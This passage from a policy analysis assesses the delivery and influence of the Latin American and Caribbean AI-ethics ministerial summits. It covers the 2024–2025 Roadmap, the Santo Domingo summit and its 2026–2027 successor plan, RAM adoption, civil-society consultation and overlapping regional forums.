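Nine of the eleven planned products were mainly documents: studies, maps, guides, methods or sets of recommendations. The other two were the workshops and the disinformation subgroup. Documents can be useful, especially to governments that cannot afford to commission their own, but the group could deliver all nine before any ministry had acted on them.

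The Roadmap names no budget, responsible country or measure of success for any product. The timelines were supposed to cover scope, milestones and participants, which would have filled part of the gap, but the focal points did not ask for costs or a way to check whether anyone used the results. If the policing study never appeared, no particular government would have failed to deliver it, and UNESCO and CAF would bear more responsibility than any of the countries in charge.

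Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America, has since set a stricter standard for the successor plan. She argues in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that the most important indicator is how many countries turn their commitments into public policy, not how many documents they produce. Of the eleven products in the first Roadmap, only the annual reports under 1.2 would have gathered anything like that information, and they concerned the use of assessment tools.

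The modest design is defensible. The focal points had one year, no staff of their own and no agreed rules for the group, and they presented the list as a set of first actions. Studying computing demand is a better use of that year than promising to build a supercomputer.

The omission of workers is harder to defend. The focal points cited an OECD estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with an average of 14% across the OECD. Yet the only two products under skills and the future of work, a literacy framework and workshops for leaders, would not provide the monitoring of workers that governments had called for in Santiago.

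## What has the process produced since Montevideo?

Since October 2024 the governments have held a third summit, adopted a third declaration and approved a new plan for 2026–2027. The evidence that they completed the first plan is much weaker. It has not been confirmed that they delivered all eleven products in the Roadmap, or that the process has directly affected national law.

### Delivery of the first Roadmap

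The best official evidence that the process has delivered results is indirect. According to an OECD analyst's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration*, governments said in June 2026 that they valued the first Roadmap's results and credited it with progress on regional instruments for governing AI. The analyst doesn't identify the instruments. Governments also have a reason to praise their own plan, so their praise is weak evidence that any particular study or guide exists.

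Neither the map of the region's AI rules (product 1.1) nor the guide to gender in digital policy (3.1) has been found. UNESCO or CAF may have released them under different titles, or officials may have circulated them privately. The other nine products are unconfirmed, though a product-by-product search of UNESCO, CAF and AGESIC publications could find some of them. The Working Group could settle which products exist by publishing the progress reviews it was supposed to carry out every six months.

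Some published work resembles the Roadmap's products. Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a research project at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, has a database of AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean, which is close to what product 1.1 was meant to be. Gutiérrez, one of the database's compilers, also wrote a 2026 UNESCO policy report on nine emerging approaches to governing AI. That report would help anyone drafting product 1.2, the method for designing regulation, but it is for lawmakers worldwide, and the Roadmap called for a method suited to the region's governments.

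UNESCO has also trained officials, which was the aim of the Roadmap's workshops for leaders (2.2). Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a programme for 30 senior officials in Ecuador, including staff of the ombudsman and the data protection authority. A second course, lasting 20 hours, was to teach telecommunications and electoral officials to use the RAM. UNESCO aimed to train 60 officials across Ecuador and Chile.

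Nothing links the database, the policy report or the courses to the Roadmap. UNESCO and CAF do a lot of AI work in the region and would have done some of it without any summit. In April 2026, for example, UNESCO launched a regional observatory on AI in education with CAF as a partner, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education in Latin America* (2026). The observatory was not one of the eleven products.

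### Why the third summit was late

Diario Digital reported that delegates chose the Dominican Republic to host the 2025 summit in October 2024, when Bartolomé Pujals headed OGTIC, the Dominican government's office for information and communication technologies. Preparations were apparently well advanced by 15 September 2025, when Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates as 2 and 3 October, with a live broadcast for people who couldn't attend.

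Ministers met on 25 and 26 June 2026, almost 21 months after Montevideo. The September announcement suggests that the organisers postponed the summit with less than three weeks to go. No official reason is known. OGTIC changed directors between the two summits, and Edgar Batista was in charge by June 2026, but there is no evidence that the change disrupted preparations.

The delay left the Working Group without a current plan for six months. The Roadmap covered 2024 and 2025, and governments didn't approve its successor until halfway through 2026.

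### Santo Domingo and the 2026–2027 roadmap

More than 20 countries took part in the Santo Domingo summit, according to Fernández (2026), in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*. At the closing session, the Dominican Republic took over the presidency of the Working Group for 2026–2027 (DiarioDigitalRD, *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The fixed term is a small improvement on Montevideo, where governments set no term for Uruguay's leadership.

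UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presents the new agenda as building on the first two declarations. In the declaration, the governments went further, describing the 2026–2027 roadmap as a move from planning to active implementation. They kept the same five lines of action and again gave themselves 12 months, so the deadline falls around June 2027, although the period in the plan's title extends to the end of that year.

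They also reaffirmed the Working Group's permanent status and declared the summit annual again, having missed the first meeting due under their own rule.

The largest change concerns disinformation. The 2024 plan was for a subgroup of national institutions, whereas the new Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence will consist of technical experts, academics and representatives of international organisations, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. The group is meant to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Its planned outputs include a playbook for responding quickly to incidents.

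Academics may be better placed than government agencies to judge what is false during an election, since they have less to gain from the answer. But they can't order a ministry or an electoral court to do anything. The group will need contacts inside those institutions, which the 2024 subgroup was supposed to provide.

The governments now plan an open online course to teach officials to take gender into account in AI policy. The course could build on the guide planned in 2024 or replace it. They also want a regional standard for data infrastructure, which sounds more demanding than the guidelines in the first Roadmap. Finally, they plan studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes, controlled settings where people can test uses of data before wider release.

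The table lists the eleven original products beside similar published work and the outputs the OECD analyst names for 2026–2027. The analyst gives only examples, so a dash in the last column doesn't mean that governments dropped the subject.

| Product in the 2024–2025 Roadmap (delivery unconfirmed) | Similar published work, with no proven link | Related output planned for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
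| 1.1 Map of AI rules | Database by Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos | — |
| 1.2 Method for designing regulation; annual reports | UNESCO policy report on nine approaches | — |
| 1.3 Disinformation subgroup | — | Specialist group; rapid-response playbook |
| 2.1 AI literacy framework | — | — |
| 2.2 Workshops for leaders | UNESCO courses for officials | — |
| 3.1 Forum and guide on gender | — | Open online course |
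| 3.2 Study of racism in public security | — | — |
| 4.1 Guide on disasters and the environment | — | — |
| 4.2 Study of AI's environmental risks | — | — |
| 5.1 Study of computing demand | — | Studies and workshops on infrastructure |
| 5.2 Guidelines on data for training AI | — | Data infrastructure standard; work on data sandboxes |

Officials could use the new playbook, course and technical standard directly, which is progress compared with a regional study. But their use still depends on each government, as it did under the first Roadmap, so they are not obviously closer to implementation than the earlier outputs.

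### Influence on national policy

UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano proposed judging the new roadmap by how many countries turn commitments into policy. The same test suits the first roadmap, but she gave no figure in July 2026. Timing alone doesn't show that the declarations influenced a measure, so good evidence would be a law or strategy that cites them, or records showing that officials changed a draft because of them.

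Uruguay's new AI strategy is hard to attribute to the summits. The government approved it seven weeks after hosting the Montevideo summit, but officials had opened the public dialogue on it four months before the Santiago summit. UNESCO and CAF may well have influenced the strategy as advisers, but they could have done so without the summits.

The RAM, which governments endorsed for the whole region in the *Declaración de Montevideo*, offers better evidence. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) cites an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. The index lists eight countries that published RAM reports after April 2025: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay had already completed theirs, bringing the total to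 fourteen.

Twelve of these fourteen are among the 15 countries that the OECD lists for Montevideo. The summits may not explain this large overlap, because governments interested in AI ethics are more likely both to attend summits and to run the RAM. Colombia, Jamaica and Paraguay were on the Montevideo panel about the RAM, so they were probably working on it before the declaration was approved. Antigua and Barbuda published a report although it does not appear on any of the country lists from Santiago, Cartagena or Montevideo.

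I think the summits probably helped UNESCO spread the RAM by giving ministers a public occasion to endorse it, though how much they helped is unknown. A RAM report is also a diagnosis, and a government can publish one and then ignore it. Globethics and the organisations it consulted urge governments to carry out the recommendations in their reports. Carrying them out would come much closer to meeting Burbano's test.

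Under product 1.2, the Working Group was supposed to report every year on the region's use of the RAM and similar tools. Globethics took its figures from an outside index, which suggests that the Working Group had not published such a report, since a regional consultation on AI governance would have been a natural place to cite it.

The same index scores countries on AI and democratic values, and the scores don't closely match summit attendance. Uruguay leads the region with 10 points. Argentina is second with 9, although it isn't on the OECD's Montevideo list. The Dominican Republic, which hosted the third summit, has 5. This is only a mild reason to doubt the summits' effect, because the index covers much that they never tried to change.

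The Dominican government most directly linked a national measure to a summit. On 25 June 2026, the first day of the Santo Domingo summit, it said it would approve a code of ethics for AI by decree within days. According to Fernández, the code would govern how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. If the president signed the decree and public bodies follow it, this would be the kind of result Burbano wants.

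Even then, the summit's contribution might be small. Officials must have drafted most of the code beforehand, and the summit may have given them a deadline, since a host government likes to have something to announce. The announcement is also only a promise, and the decree remains unconfirmed.

### The missing word "sovereignty"

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, objects that the Santo Domingo agreement omits the word "sovereignty". For him, sovereignty implies using knowledge generated by and for the region. He didn't attend the summit, and he welcomes other parts of the agreement, including the work on disinformation.

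The word doesn't appear in the OECD analyst's summary either. That is consistent with his reading, but only the full declaration and roadmap could confirm it. If he is right, the governments dropped a term they had used in Montevideo.

The word's absence matters only as much as the word would have added. It added little in Montevideo, because governments attached no budget or specific task to it. The organisations in the Globethics consultation offer a more useful version, asking for international cooperation to support technological sovereignty through regional computing infrastructure, independent capacity to audit AI systems, training and retention of skilled people, and use of the RAM to identify each country's gaps.

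The 2026–2027 roadmap includes lines of action on infrastructure and skills. The OECD's summary of the outputs doesn't list independent auditing. If auditing is missing, that would matter more than a missing word, because a government that can't examine a foreign company's system has to rely on the company's description of it, whatever the government has declared about sovereignty.

The other obstacle is a lack of investment. The 2025 Latin American AI index, cited by Globethics, found that the region attracts only 1.12% of global investment in AI. Lecumberry's objection is therefore a fair comment on the governments' ambitions, but restoring the word would not by itself reduce the region's dependence on foreign technology.

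Luciana Benotti warns that AI is worsening the exploitation of workers, making junior technology jobs harder for graduates to get and increasing pressure on experienced staff. She thinks regional coordination on this is very necessary. The Santiago Declaration expressed concern for workers, and governments kept "talent and the future of work" as a line of action in Santo Domingo, but none of the outputs in the OECD's summary deals with working conditions.

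### Civil society's access

Critics often complain that governments and companies dominate AI governance in Latin America. LACNIC's *De la Red a los algoritmos* makes this criticism of regional processes, and adds that people who respond to consultations can't trace what became of their comments. It doesn't single out the ministerial summits, but parts of its criticism apply to them. In the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina*, governments promised the widest possible participation under their own leadership, but gave outside groups no seat in the Working Group and no right to comment on drafts.

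Defenders can point to the consultation around the third summit. Globethics organised the consultation with UNESCO, with support from OGTIC, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The 30 participating organisations came from ten countries, along with some regional and international bodies. They also had access to senior officials. The agenda, Globethics' *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026), lists Batista and the head of the Dominican government's ethics office among those giving the welcome.

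This is a good reply to the charge that the organisers excluded civil society, but not to the charge that civil society had little influence on the text. The organisations met on 24 June, the day before the summit opened, at an institute that trains diplomats. Their preparatory webinar took place only five days earlier. If officials had settled most of the new roadmap in advance, as they seem to have done in Montevideo, the meeting came too late to change much.

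The consultation's organisers wanted a position paper for a different forum, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The summit gave the organisations a place to meet and some official attention, and they addressed their recommendations to states and international organisations generally.

In the paper, the organisations ask for participation to become a "binding procedural condition", with access to information, protection against reprisals and the power to request an audit when an AI system poses serious risks. They also want binding international instruments and prohibitions on AI systems incompatible with human rights. Governments offered none of this in the Santiago or Montevideo declarations. The organisations nonetheless list the summits and their declarations among the region's strengths.

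As an easy first step, the Working Group could publish its next draft roadmap some weeks before a summit and afterwards explain which comments it accepted. Governments would still make the final decision.

### Overlap with other forums

The summits compete for officials' time with several other meetings on much the same subject. Colombia's ministerial meeting in Cartagena took place eight weeks before the Montevideo summit. Of the 17 countries named in the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias*, 12 are also on the OECD's list for Montevideo. Most of the 17 governments therefore approved two regional declarations on AI governance within two months.

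The AI group that Chilean bodies and AGESIC coordinated in 2024 under the eLAC digital agenda worked on some of the same topics as the ethics Working Group. CEPAL described it as a space for technical debate on the concepts and methods behind AI policy. That October, governments assigned the ethics Working Group a method for designing regulation, work that would have suited either group.

The leadership also overlaps. CEPAL records that Chile chaired its ministerial conference in November 2024, with Uruguay and the Dominican Republic among the six vice-chairs. The same three countries have taken turns leading the ethics Working Group. This should make coordination easier, since a few governments can see both agendas, but it also means the work repeatedly falls on the same small teams.

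About three months after the AI summit, Santo Domingo hosted a ministerial meeting on digital government for 20 countries. Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *La República Dominicana será sede de la IX Reunión Ministerial* (2026) gave the planned dates as 1 and 2 October. OGTIC's Batista named the ethical use of AI as one of the meeting's regional priorities, according to Acento's *República Dominicana reúne a más de 20 países* (2026).

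CAF has also contributed to the crowding. It took part with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in a regional dialogue on digital governance, covering regulation, data and sovereignty. The resulting report, UNDP's *Los Retos de la Gobernanza Digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026), includes its own roadmap, with regional actions and a timetable. A ministry official looking for the region's AI plan could reasonably be unsure which one to follow.

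Most recently, the Ibero-American community, which brings together Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Europe and the Americas, launched an Alliance for Artificial Intelligence at a ministerial meeting in Madrid on 3 November 2026. Its aims include responsible AI and stronger digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The accompanying Madrid Declaration has thirteen priorities for safe, ethical and responsible AI, according to El Día's article of the same title (2026).

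The alliance gives most Latin American governments another place to pursue similar aims, this time with Spain and Portugal. It doesn't make the ministerial summits redundant, because English-speaking Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Guyana are outside the Ibero-American community. A common position can also be hard to reach. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the alliance and the declaration, although both had signed the Santiago Declaration three years earlier.
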